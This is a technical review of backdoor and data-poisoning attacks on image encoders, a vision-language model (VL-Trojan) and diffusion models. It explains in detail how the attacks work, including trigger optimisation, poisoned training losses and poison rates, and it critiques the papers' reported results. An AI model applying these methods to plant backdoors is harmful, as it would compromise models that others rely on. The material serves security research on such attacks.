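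*BadCLIP++* (2026), a successor to the 2024 attack, aims to make the backdoor survive later fine-tuning. It uses a small trigger that resembles a QR code and poisons images that already lie close to the target. During training, it also pulls triggered embeddings closer together, moves them towards the centre of the target class, and discourages changes to weights that matter for the backdoor. The paper argues mathematically that the gradients of clean fine-tuning and of the backdoor then point in similar directions, so fine-tuning on clean data does not undo the backdoor.

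In tests with five architectures, eleven datasets and nineteen defences, *BadCLIP++* reports a near-perfect ASR and no loss of clean accuracy with 0.3% of the data poisoned. This poisoning rate is 30 times the 0.01% with which Carlini and Terzis reached an ASR of about 50%, and six times the 0.05% (1,500 pairs out of 3 million) used in the tests of *CleanCLIP* (2023), a defence for image-text models. Some of the techniques in *BadCLIP++* also act on the training process, which an attacker who can only post captioned pictures on the web does not control.

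### VL-Trojan: a trigger for a model that writes text

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *VL-Trojan*, attacked OpenFlamingo, which answers questions about pictures using a CLIP image encoder connected to a language model. Users adapt such a model by training it on examples of pictures, instructions and answers, which changes only the layers between the image encoder and the language model. The attacker contributes some of the examples and knows the public image encoder, but not the rest of the model.

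An ordinary patch works badly here because the fixed encoder cannot learn to notice it. A picture with the patch has almost the same embedding as the picture without it, so the poisoned data asks the connecting layers to produce two different answers from nearly the same input. The attacker therefore optimises a trigger that the encoder already represents as something distinctive. A small network turns random numbers into the trigger, and gradient descent through the frozen encoder lowers

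$$\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\Big[\cos\big(f(\hat{x}_i), f(x_i)\big) + \cos\big(f(\hat{x}_i), h(y_i)\big)\Big] \;-\; \beta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\cos\big(f(\hat{x}_i), f(\hat{x}_{i+1})\big).$$

Here $f$ and $h$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $\hat{x}_i$ is the picture $x_i$ with the trigger, and $y_i$ is the clean picture's text. Lowering the first part moves the triggered picture away from both the clean picture and its text. Lowering the second part moves different triggered pictures closer together. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two parts.

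This loss does not include the attacker's chosen answer. In the attacks on encoders trained only on images, the trigger has to lead to the target class, because the attacker does not control how the later classifier labels each region of the embedding space. Here the attacker supplies the answers in the poisoned examples, so the trigger can map pictures to any region that contains no clean pictures. The instruction training then connects that region with the chosen answer. The Trojaning Attack on classifiers worked in the same two stages, but used chosen neurons instead of a region of the embedding space.

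Liang and colleagues report an ASR of 99.82% with 116 poisoned examples, which is 62.52 percentage points above the attacks they compared it with. This result assumes the attacker has the victim's exact image encoder. They acknowledge that an image trigger optimised on a different encoder transfers less well, and add a text trigger for that case. Text consists of separate characters, so the attacker has no gradient to follow and instead tries each possible next character, keeps the few that change the instruction's embedding most, and continues from those.

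### Encoder attacks and defences since 2025

Recent work on encoders trained only on images has moved further towards triggers that adapt to the image or the training method. *DSBA* (2026) proposes a trigger that varies between images and uses joint optimisation to make it hard to see and robust. It also describes an attack, IMPERATIVE, that tackles the damage done by random alterations differently, by keeping triggered images statistically distinct from ordinary altered ones. Without this separation, an encoder that learns to ignore colour changes, for example, could also learn to ignore a trigger made of them. *FIDA* (2026) extends attacks of this kind to face encoders.

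Defence research still often uses older triggers. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) tests its defence for self-supervised encoders against CTRL and BadEncoder. The CTRL tests poison 0.5% of the training data, while BadEncoder needs control of training and uses a white square in the corner of the image as its trigger. On CIFAR-10, the paper sets the CTRL trigger's strength to 100, whereas the original attack used 50 for the poisoned images and 100 only at test time. A defence that removes these older triggers may not remove an optimised one, as results for distillation and CLP have already shown.

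*DEFUSE* notes that most detectors built for classifiers fail on self-supervised encoders, and that some newer detectors first group the embeddings into substitute classes to reuse the old methods. It instead turns suspicious embeddings back into images with a generative model, so it needs no classes.

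## Why trigger optimisation is harder for diffusion models

A diffusion model may call its network 1,000 times in sequence to generate one image, while a classifier or an encoder needs only one call per image. An attacker who controls training can plant a backdoor with a fixed trigger fairly easily, because training can skip most of this sequence. Finding a better trigger by gradient descent is harder, because the gradient has to pass back through the sequence of calls.

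### Adding noise and removing it

Training starts with the forward process, which mixes a training image $x_0$ with noise. At step $t$ out of $T$, the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is an image of independent random values with mean 0 and variance 1. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of factors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_t$, each slightly below 1, so it falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. For example, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, each pixel is 0.5 times the original plus 0.87 times the noise.

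The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to estimate the noise, by minimising $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$. To generate a picture, a program called a sampler draws pure noise $x_T$ and repeats the following step from $t=T$ down to $t=1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - \kappa_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

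Each step subtracts the estimated noise multiplied by $\kappa_t$, rescales the result and, except for the last step, adds a little fresh noise $z_t$ of strength $\sigma_t$. This is the sampler of DDPM, the standard early diffusion model. Training needs only one network call per example because the forward equation gives $x_t$ directly for any step, but generation has to go through the steps in order.

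### Planting a backdoor with a fixed trigger

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a term for the trigger to the forward process. *TooBad* gives the general form, here with $y$ for the target image:

$$x'_t = a(t)\,y + b(t)\,\epsilon + c(t)\,\delta .$$

The weights $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ are usually the same as in the clean process, while $c(t)$ grows from 0 to about 1. The path therefore runs from the target image at step 0 to noise containing the trigger at step $T$. A network that learns to reverse this path turns triggered noise into the target. Clean training examples still follow the ordinary equation, so the network still turns noise without the trigger into ordinary images.

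Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) introduced one of the first such attacks, BadDiffusion, in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* They set $c(t) = 1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and in place of $\delta$ they used $r$, a clean training image with the trigger pasted on it. Subtracting $r$ from both sides shows why this works. What remains is the ordinary forward process, applied to the difference between the target and $r$. The attacker's loss on poisoned examples is

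$$\left\lVert\, \epsilon + \frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\; r - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t) \right\rVert^2 .$$

The network has to output the noise plus a multiple of $r$, which is about half of $r$ when the image is still mostly noise. The standard sampler subtracts the network's output, so it gradually removes the trigger without any change to its code.

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model, using a grey box or a stop sign as the trigger and pictures such as a shoe or a hat as the target. They measured the attack's success by the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated image and the target. They measured the quality of ordinary images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough in most settings. On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs,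 a trigger in the shape of glasses produced a picture of a cat at a poison rate of 20%. Even at 50%, FID was about 10% better than for the original model, possibly because the attack also gave the model extra training.

Chen, Song and Li (2023), in *TrojDiff*, chose different weights. They shrink the noise by a factor $\gamma$ and blend in the trigger with weight $1-\gamma$, which gives

$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\big(\gamma\epsilon + (1-\gamma)\delta\big).$$

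The trigger therefore appears earlier in the forward process than in BadDiffusion:

| $\bar\alpha_t$ | Weight of target | Weight of trigger image, BadDiffusion | Weight of trigger, TrojDiff (before multiplying by $1-\gamma$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that TrojDiff needs a separate schedule for how much trigger to add at each step, whereas BadDiffusion reuses the noise schedule. Chen and colleagues compute TrojDiff's schedule numerically.

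The target in TrojDiff can be a single picture or a whole class of images. Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate of up to 96.90% on the CelebA face dataset for a class the model already generates, and above 98% for classes from outside the training data. For a single picture, the MSE was as low as about 0.0001. The network estimates only $\epsilon$ and doesn't remove the trigger, so the attacker has to run an altered sampler that subtracts it. This suits an attacker who operates the model, but not one who publishes it and wants the backdoor to work in other people's unmodified software.

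### Samplers and the size of the correction

Few people run all 1,000 random sampling steps. Many faster samplers add no noise after the start, so the starting noise alone determines the image. BadDiffusion fails on these samplers, and *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) explains why.

In the limit of very small steps, a deterministic sampler gives the network's estimate half the weight that a random sampler does. Half the weight is correct for the noise, because a deterministic sampler adds none back and so has less to remove. But it must remove just as much of the trigger, so the part of the estimate that removes the trigger must be twice as large. In VillanDiffusion's loss, that part is proportional to $2/(1+\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ is 1 for random samplers and 0 for deterministic ones. BadDiffusion's loss corresponds to $\zeta=1$, so a deterministic sampler applies only half the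 trigger correction needed.

Chou and colleagues tested this by varying the randomness of one sampler. The main text and supplement of their paper contradict each other on the outcome. According to the supplement, which agrees with the theory, BadDiffusion got worse as the randomness fell. Li, Ma and Cheng (2024) also found in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models* that a BadDiffusion backdoor was ineffective with a deterministic sampler.

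VillanDiffusion also covers score-based models, in which the weight of the image stays constant while the noise grows, and latent diffusion models, which generate a compressed form of the image. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded across seven samplers at a poison rate of about 10%. On CelebA-HQ, it succeeded at 20%, but FID rose by 25% to 85%, so images generated without the trigger became noticeably worse.

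The choice of sampler also affects defences. In their first paper, Chou and colleagues found by accident that clipping pixel values to the range from −1 to 1 at every step disabled BadDiffusion, with little effect on ordinary images. When they tried this on VillanDiffusion with deterministic samplers, most backdoors survived and the quality of ordinary images fell sharply.

A trigger can also be a word in the text prompt. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with its text encoder frozen. The invented word "mignneko" worked well as a trigger. But when the trigger word barely changed the prompt's embedding, the model produced the target about equally often with and without it. The attacker in VL-Trojan had the same problem using ordinary patches with a frozen image encoder, and solved it by optimising the trigger.

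### From the finished picture back to the trigger

Suppose the attacker wants to compute $\delta$ on a frozen diffusion model, as Narcissus does on a classifier. There is no class score to push up, because the network returns an estimate of noise. The attacker can instead measure how far the finished picture is from the target:

$$L(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\big\lVert S_\theta(\epsilon+\delta) - y \big\rVert^2 ,$$

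where $S_\theta$ stands for the whole chain of denoising steps. Li and colleagues use a loss of this form. It may be a less helpful guide than a class score, which small changes to the pixels can raise. Because a clean diffusion model almost never generates the target, the best trigger may lower the loss only a little until the attacker also changes the weights. If the target is a class, as it can be in TrojDiff, the attacker could score the finished picture with a classifier, but the gradient would still have to pass through the chain.

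By the chain rule, the effect of the starting noise on the picture is a product with one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_T} = J_1 J_2 \cdots J_T, \qquad J_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(I - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}\right).$$

With 1,000 sampling steps, each trigger update takes 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes through the network. A thousand updates therefore take a million passes in each direction, even with only one noise sample per update. On a classifier, the same number of updates with one image each would take a thousand passes in each direction.

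Memory is a more immediate limit. The derivative of a layer depends on the values that passed through it. The derivative of $x^2$ is $2x$, so the computer must keep $x$ to work backwards. Li and colleagues explain that the attacker must store all intermediate results during sampling, which they consider infeasible for the many steps of DDPM. If the intermediate results of one network call take up 1 GB, 10 steps need 10 GB, which fits on one good graphics card, but 1,000 steps need a terabyte.

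The product can also make the gradient very small or very large. In a toy model where every step multiplies the gradient by the same number, a gain of 0.99 per step leaves about 0.00004 of it after 1,000 steps, while a gain of 1.01 enlarges it about 21,000 times. Rescaling the gradient would fix either case. It would not help if the gain were 0.99 for some patterns of pixels and 1.01 for others, because the second group would outweigh the first by a factor of nearly 500 million and dominate the update. In real denoising, the gain varies with the step, the image and the pattern, so these figures only illustrate how sensitive a long product is to small differences.

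### Random inputs, unknown samplers and control of training

Every generated picture starts from new noise, so the trigger must work on noise the attacker has never seen. The attacker estimates the gradient by averaging over many samples, and halving the estimate's random error takes four times as many. A random sampler makes the estimate noisier still by adding fresh noise at every step. Universal perturbations for classifiers must also work on new inputs, but each sample requires one pass through a network instead of a whole chain of passes.

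A network can recognise a faint trigger despite the noise. Suppose the trigger changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2, up or down, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A person would see only noise. A detector built for this pattern can multiply each value by the trigger's sign and add up the results. The average total for triggered noise is then about 11 standard deviations above the average for ordinary noise, so the detector would hardly ever make a mistake. Training can therefore plant a backdoor with a trigger this faint, provided the network learns to detect it.

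An attacker who publishes a model does not know which sampler its users will choose. VillanDiffusion's loss covers both random and deterministic samplers, but the attacker has to choose $\zeta$ before training. Optimising the trigger adds a similar risk, since the gradient is specific to one sampler and number of steps. A trigger that brings that sampler close to the target may work less well with another.

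Finally, the attacker usually has to control training. In BadNets, an attacker can add mislabelled pictures to a dataset and let the victim train the model. But if an attacker adds copies of the target image to a diffusion model's training data, the victim's training code mixes them with ordinary noise centred on zero. The model may learn to generate the target occasionally, but it is never trained on triggered noise, so it cannot learn to respond to it. BadDiffusion, TrojDiff and VillanDiffusion therefore change the forward process and the loss on poisoned examples.

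Text prompts are an exception because they are part of the training data. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on diffusion models, describes an attack on text-to-image models that only mislabels some of the training data with the target prompt, without changing the diffusion process.

### What shorter sampling saves

DDIM is a sampler that works with the same trained network as DDPM but can skip steps and run without fresh noise. In its deterministic form, it goes from step $t$ to any earlier step $s$ by

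$$x_s = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_s}\;\tilde{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_s}\;\hat\epsilon, \qquad \tilde{x}_0 = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{\bar\alpha_t}-1}\;\hat\epsilon .$$

The sampler uses the network's predicted noise, $\hat\epsilon$, to estimate the finished picture, $\tilde{x}_0$, then adds the same noise back at the level for step $s$. Setting $s = t-100$ shortens a chain of 1,000 steps to 10, which cuts both the computation and the stored results by a factor of 100. Li and colleagues used 10 steps for CIFAR-10, 3 for CelebA-HQ and 5 for an image-editing model.

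Removing the fresh noise may also keep the gradient from vanishing. The effect can be calculated exactly when the training images are random noise, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every pixel. The best possible network then returns $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,x_t$, and each DDPM step becomes $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_t + \sigma_t z_t$. Over the whole chain, this multiplies the gradient by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$, which is almost zero, because the sampler has replaced nearly all of the starting noise with fresh noise. DDIM with small steps passes the starting noise through almost unchanged, so the multiplier stays close to 1. Photographs are not random noise, and a backdoored network behaves differently from this one, but the example shows how a random sampler can erase most of a trigger placed only in the starting noise.

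Taking fewer steps does not by itself stop gradients from shrinking or growing. In the toy model, ten steps with a gain of 0.99 leave about 90% of the gradient, but each step in a 10-step chain is larger than a step in a 1,000-step chain, so its gain may not be 0.99. If the 10-step chain approximates the 1,000-step chain well, a small change in the starting noise must change the picture by about as much in both. Otherwise, the gradient may be easier to use, but it is the gradient of a different sampler from the one the victim runs. With only three steps, the optimisation could also find a trigger that exploits errors specific to the short chain.

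### What recomputation saves

An attacker can backpropagate through all 1,000 steps and still avoid most of the storage. During the forward pass, the computer saves only the image $x_t$ at each step and discards the network's intermediate results. During the backward pass, it reruns the network on each saved image, computes that step's gradient and discards the new intermediate results. REPLAY similarly recomputes results instead of storing them all when it computes gradients through a training run.

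The saved images take little memory. At four bytes per value, 1,000 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each take about 12 MB, and 1,000 colour images of 256×256 pixels take about 790 MB. The computer also needs memory for the intermediate results of only one network call, so in the earlier example these take 1 GB instead of a terabyte.

Recomputation adds a second forward call at every step. If a backward call takes about twice as long as a forward one, a common rule of thumb, each update takes the time of 4,000 forward calls instead of 3,000. Ten steps of DDIM with everything stored would take the time of only 30. Recomputation solves the memory problem and gives the gradient for the full chain, but the running time is still long and the gradient can still shrink or grow.

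### Whether classifier methods carry over

*TooBad* is wrong, if taken literally, to state that trigger optimisation methods for classifiers and contrastive models "are not applicable" to diffusion models because of their thousands of denoising steps. Each denoising step consists of additions, multiplications and a call to a network trained by gradient descent, so it has a gradient, and so does a chain of steps. Even the clipping defence blocks the gradient only for pixels outside the permitted range. *TooBad* itself freezes a clean model and optimises the trigger by projected gradient descent, the same basic procedure that Zeng and colleagues used for Narcissus, with a different loss.

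In an appendix, Li and colleagues argue more carefully that classifier methods "cannot be directly or easily extended" to diffusion models, for two main reasons. They say that the attacker has to control training closely, whereas a classifier attack only needs poisoned data, and that a suitable backdoor objective is much harder to design. They conclude that the loss and the training procedure need to be redesigned. Their argument concerns how much has to change and does not imply that the gradient is unavailable. The first contrast is also overstated, because they cite LIRA as a classifier attack that uses bi-level optimisation, and LIRA's attacker controls training too.

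The number of network calls, the memory use and the need to average over random noise are computational obstacles, which more computing power, shorter sampling or recomputation can reduce. The missing class score requires only a different loss. Uneven gradients are harder to categorise, because extra computing power does not restore a gradient direction that a long product of Jacobians has almost eliminated.

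Triggers in the starting noise fundamentally require control of training, because an attacker who only supplies images cannot make the victim's ordinary training code produce triggered noise, however good the trigger is. The sampler is also partly a fundamental obstacle, because no single choice of $\zeta$ gives the exact correction for both random and deterministic samplers. An attacker who controls training can still optimise a trigger despite both problems. UIBDiffusion avoids the denoising chain by optimising its trigger on an ordinary image classifier, while Li and colleagues and *TooBad* backpropagate through the chain.

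## Using a classifier to make triggers for diffusion models

An attacker can optimise a trigger on an auxiliary classifier, where each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and then train the diffusion model to respond to the finished trigger. This avoids optimising through the diffusion model's denoising chain.

### How UIBDiffusion makes its trigger

*UIBDiffusion* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) starts from universal adversarial perturbations. These are similar to the patterns Liao and colleagues computed for road signs, but they only need to make the classifier choose a wrong class, not a particular one. Triggers made with the original algorithm for such perturbations had a low attack success rate (ASR) in diffusion models, so Han and colleagues trained a network to generate the pattern instead.

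The generator turns random numbers into a faint pattern $\tau$, which the attacker adds to an image, and a spatial distortion $f$, which moves its pixels slightly. It learns by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{G}} = -\mathcal{H}\big(\mathcal{C}(x \otimes f + \tau),\, \mathcal{C}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a frozen image classifier, $\otimes$ applies the distortion, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the new prediction moves away from the original one. If the classifier still gives the original class a probability of 0.9, the loss is −0.11. If that probability drops to 0.1, the loss falls to −2.30. Training proceeds as follows:

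1. The generator produces $\tau$ and $f$, and the attacker rescales each to a fixed limit.
2. The attacker distorts an image, adds $\tau$ and runs the classifier on the result.
3. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the generator, whose weights change to lower the loss.
4. After many images, the attacker keeps $\tau$ as the trigger and discards the distortion.

The classifier always receives $\tau$ together with the distortion, so $\tau$ may be less effective alone. Han and colleagues do not report how often $\tau$ fools the classifier without the distortion.

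To plant the trigger, they use VillanDiffusion's loss, but instead of pasting a patch onto the image $x$, they add the trigger $\tau$ to get $r = x + s\tau$, where $s$ sets the trigger's strength. They fine-tune a public CIFAR-10 model on this loss for 50 passes through the data. As with VillanDiffusion, the attacker controls training, publishes the model and later adds the trigger to the starting noise.

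### Success rates and image quality

With 5% of the training data poisoned and a picture of a hat as the target, the ASR was 100%, compared with 56% for VillanDiffusion's visible trigger. The advantage disappeared at higher poison rates. At 10%, the images from both attacks had a structural similarity of 0.99 to the target, where 1 means identical.

Results with a shoe as the target show how the poison rate affected ordinary images. Lower MSE and FID are better:

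| Share of training data poisoned | ASR | MSE from target | FID of ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.2405 | 20.34 |
| 5% | 100% | 0.0027 | 19.07 |
| 20% | 100% | 0.0002 | 19.94 |
| 50% | 100% | 0.00004 | 22.79 |
| 90% | 100% | 0.000002 | 38.01 |

An attacker has no reason to go beyond the lowest of these rates, at which ordinary images were as good as the unpoisoned model's.

Han and colleagues also report an ASR of 100% with all eleven samplers they tried. Their results for a score-based model do not support their claim that the trigger is universal, meaning that it works with any diffusion model. ASR for that model was 12% with half of the training data poisoned and reached 82% only at 98%, when FID had risen from 24.22 to 73.30. They made a separate trigger for larger face photographs, and its ASR reached 100% at a poison rate of 20%.

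The choice of classifier made little difference. Triggers computed on VGG and ResNet, two common image classifiers, both had an ASR of 100% at a 5% poison rate, with FIDs of 19.57 and 18.96 respectively. An attacker therefore does not need to match the classifier to the diffusion model, which matters because there is no obvious way to do so.

### Does fooling a classifier help?

It isn't obvious why a pattern that makes a classifier err should also make a good trigger for a diffusion model. Han and colleagues explain that a diffusion backdoor needs a clear shift in the distribution of the starting noise, and that their trigger shifts it about as much as a visible trigger does.

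This shift is easy to calculate, because adding $\tau$ to the starting noise changes only its mean. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\tau, I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tau \rVert_2^2 .$$

The divergence depends only on the trigger's $L_2$ norm, so a random pattern with the same norm shifts the noise just as far, whether or not it fools a classifier. The shifts also differ by this measure. Han and colleagues report $L_2$ distances between clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images of 1.80 for their trigger and 6.21 for earlier ones. If the attacker adds the triggers to the noise at those strengths, the divergences are about 1.6 and 19.3.

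The closest test of the explanation compares the generator's trigger, which reached an ASR of 100%, with an original universal perturbation, which reached 43.75%. Both patterns were computed to fool a classifier, so fooling one is not enough for a high ASR. Han and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger shift caused by their trigger, but they don't give the two norms. If they are right, a stronger pattern from any source might work as well. The missing control is a random pattern of equal strength, planted at the same poison rate. The comparison of VGG with ResNet doesn't replace it, because both triggers reached 100% and a random one might have done so too.

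The reported strength also seems inconsistent with the reported success. A model can only respond to differences between triggered and ordinary noise, however well it learns. For a trigger of norm $d$, the rate at which triggered noise produces the target can exceed the rate for ordinary noise by at most $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1.80$, this is 63 percentage points. If the distances refer to pixel values from 0 to 1, the norm doubles on the diffusion model's scale of −1 to 1, and the limit rises to 93 points. Even then, a model with an ASR of 100% would have to produce the target from at least 7% of ordinary noise, which the good FID scores make unlikely.

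Han and colleagues also mention that an unpoisoned DDPM produces black images from noise that contains the trigger, although such a faint pattern should hardly affect it. The most likely explanation is that the pattern they add to the noise is stronger than the one they measured on photographs, perhaps because the two are scaled differently. The trigger may well be imperceptible in the poisoned images, but the experiments don't show how faint it can be in the noise.

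### DIFF2: a diffusion model that guards a classifier

Some systems use a diffusion model to protect a classifier, so the attacker's objective should include the classifier. In adversarial purification, the user adds moderate noise to each incoming picture to drown out any adversarial perturbation, and a diffusion model removes the noise before the picture reaches the classifier. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2024) attack this defence with a backdoor called DIFF2. They blend a trigger $r$ into the picture $x$, as in the Blended attack, to give $x_r = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha r$. They found that an $\alpha$ of about 0.06 gave the best balance between attack success and visibility.

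Ideally, the attacker would solve

$$\min_{r,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\ell_{\text{diff}}(x;\theta) + \lambda_1\, \ell\big(f(\phi_\theta(x_r)),\, y^{*}\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell_{\text{diff}}$ is the ordinary diffusion loss, $\phi_\theta$ is the whole purification process, $f$ is a surrogate classifier, $\ell$ is its classification loss and $y^{*}$ is the target class. The second term requires a gradient through purification, which by default adds noise up to step 75 and then removes it. Li and colleagues avoid this by splitting the term in two. One part asks the diffusion model to restore $x_r$ faithfully, and the other asks $x_r$ to fool the classifier without any purification. The attacker then makes two updates:

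1. With the classifier frozen, gradient descent changes $r$ to lower $\sum_x \ell(f(x_r), y^{*})$ until the loss stops falling.
2. With $r$ fixed, gradient descent changes the diffusion model's weights to lower $\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert \epsilon^{*} - \epsilon_\theta(x_{r,t},t)\rVert^2$, where $x_t$ and $x_{r,t}$ are noisy versions of the clean and triggered pictures, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^{*}$ are the noise in them.

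Li and colleagues' algorithm finishes optimising the trigger before it starts updating the model and never returns to the trigger, although they say that they "co-optimize" the two. LIRA alternates between them. The later version of the paper by Li, Pang and colleagues, *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, keeps the same order as the earlier one.

The second update is ordinary diffusion training on both kinds of picture. The model learns to treat triggered pictures as normal and restores them with the trigger intact, which then fools the classifier as any adversarial perturbation would. The table compares clean and backdoored DDPMs:

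| Measure | Clean diffusion model | Backdoored diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, CIFAR-10 | 10.4% | 78.4% |
| ASR, CIFAR-100 | 0.8% | 77.2% |
| ASR, CelebA faces in eight classes | 18.7% | 62.1% |
| Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with ordinary adversarial perturbations (PGD) | 86.3% | 84.5% |

A clean diffusion model removes most of the same trigger's effect, so the high ASR comes from the backdoor. A user who tested only ordinary and adversarial images would see almost no sign of it.

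DIFF2 also weakens robustness certification, which guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change a prediction. On CIFAR-10, at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5, the share of triggered pictures with a guaranteed correct prediction fell from 59.8% to 8.7%. For clean pictures it fell only from 61.4% to 59.8%.

The second update uses the ordinary training loss, so the attacker can leave it to the victim. Li and colleagues added triggered pictures to the CIFAR-10 data used to fine-tune a clean DDPM. After purification, the classifier misclassified 41.5% of triggered pictures when 0.3% of the data was poisoned, and 79.1% when 2% was poisoned. An attacker must control training to use triggers in the starting noise, but this trigger is part of the picture, so an attacker who supplies only images can plant it.

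Like other adversarial perturbations, the trigger transfers poorly to some architectures, and adversarial training weakens it. A trigger computed on a ResNet-18 classifier had an ASR of 67.5% to 75.4% against three other convolutional networks but 10.4% against a vision transformer, which is about chance for ten classes. Adding a transformer to the surrogates raised the ASR against the vision transformer to 36.5%. Training the victim's classifier on adversarial examples cut the ASR against ResNet-50 to 10.0%, though clean accuracy was then only 80.1%. An attacker who anticipated this defence and used a similarly trained surrogate and a stronger trigger reached 28.1%.

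Li and colleagues also tried a fixed 5×5 patch. A patch doesn't fool the classifier by itself, so the diffusion model had to learn to turn patched pictures into adversarial ones. The ASR on CIFAR-10 was 73.8%, close to that of the optimised trigger, but clean accuracy fell to 80.6% and training often collapsed. Optimising the trigger on a classifier helps in DIFF2 because the diffusion model only has to preserve a pattern that already fools the classifier. UIBDiffusion's trigger doesn't have this advantage, because the generated image isn't passed to a classifier.

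### Passing a backdoor on through synthetic training data

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model to plant backdoors in classifiers. People with few labelled photographs increasingly use text-to-image models to generate more. The attack, Eidolon, makes Stable Diffusion respond to certain prompts for the target class, such as ones with a common misspelling of "cat", with pictures of another class that contain a trigger patch. The user labels these pictures as cats, and any classifier trained on them learns to associate the patch with cats, much as in BadNets.

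The attacker optimises the patch against a frozen CLIP model, so that CLIP assigns patched pictures of other classes to the target class. The full method also puts Stable Diffusion's autoencoder in the optimisation. The autoencoder converts between pictures and the compressed form in which the model generates them, so including it favours patches that survive the conversion. The attacker then trains the model to draw the patch. Al Nahian and colleagues compared three patches on CIFAR-10:

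| Patch | Poisoned images that pass a label check | ASR of the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.50% | 3.36% |
| Optimised on CLIP alone | 0.60% | 3.50% |
| Optimised on CLIP with the autoencoder | 97.22% | 99.76% |

Before training the final classifier, Al Nahian and colleagues used BLIP, another image-text model, to remove images that did not seem to match their labels. This removed almost every poisoned image in the first two rows, so the classifier had little chance to learn either patch. The second row therefore does not prove that the classifier's gradient alone cannot plant a backdoor. The experiment does show that a patch optimised on CLIP alone no longer fooled an image-text model after Stable Diffusion had reproduced it. The strength of the surrogate also mattered, as a smaller CLIP model gave a pass rate of only 34.80%.

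The full method had an average ASR of 98.51% across seven CIFAR-10 classifiers. When only 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger word, the ASR was still 50.26%. Purifying test pictures with a clean diffusion model reduced one classifier's ASR from 99.80% to 18.68%, but also reduced its accuracy from 85.56% to 52.62%.

### A clean-label attack without a classifier

*Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps each poisoned picture consistent with its caption. The attacker adds nearly imperceptible noise to the pictures, and the trigger is a combination of a synonym and an unusual sentence structure in the prompt. The abstract does not say how the attacker makes the noise. According to Papernotes, a website that summarises research papers, they optimise it in the compressed form used by Stable Diffusion:

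$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert z_s + \delta - z_t \rVert_2^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 0.10 ,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_t$ are the compressed versions of the original picture and a picture of the target. The perturbations are therefore optimised, but without a classifier, and $\delta$ is not the trigger. The method is closer to feature collision, which also moves a poisoned image towards another image's features.

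Gradient descent isn't necessary for this formula. Each compressed value contributes separately to the distance, so the best $\delta$ is $z_t - z_s$ with every value clipped to between −0.10 and 0.10. For example, if a value differs by 0.7, the attacker adds 0.10. Papernotes describes an iterative method, which can at best reach the same answer. This method gives an average ASR of 97.2%, as judged by people, with 50 poisoned pictures among more than 3,000 clean ones.

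### What the classifier's gradient leaves out

The attacker wants a trigger that works well after the diffusion model has trained on it. UIBDiffusion's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathcal{G}}$ contains neither the diffusion model's weights nor the target image, so its gradient shows how to change $\tau$ to fool the classifier more, but not how to make the link from trigger to target easier for the diffusion model to learn.

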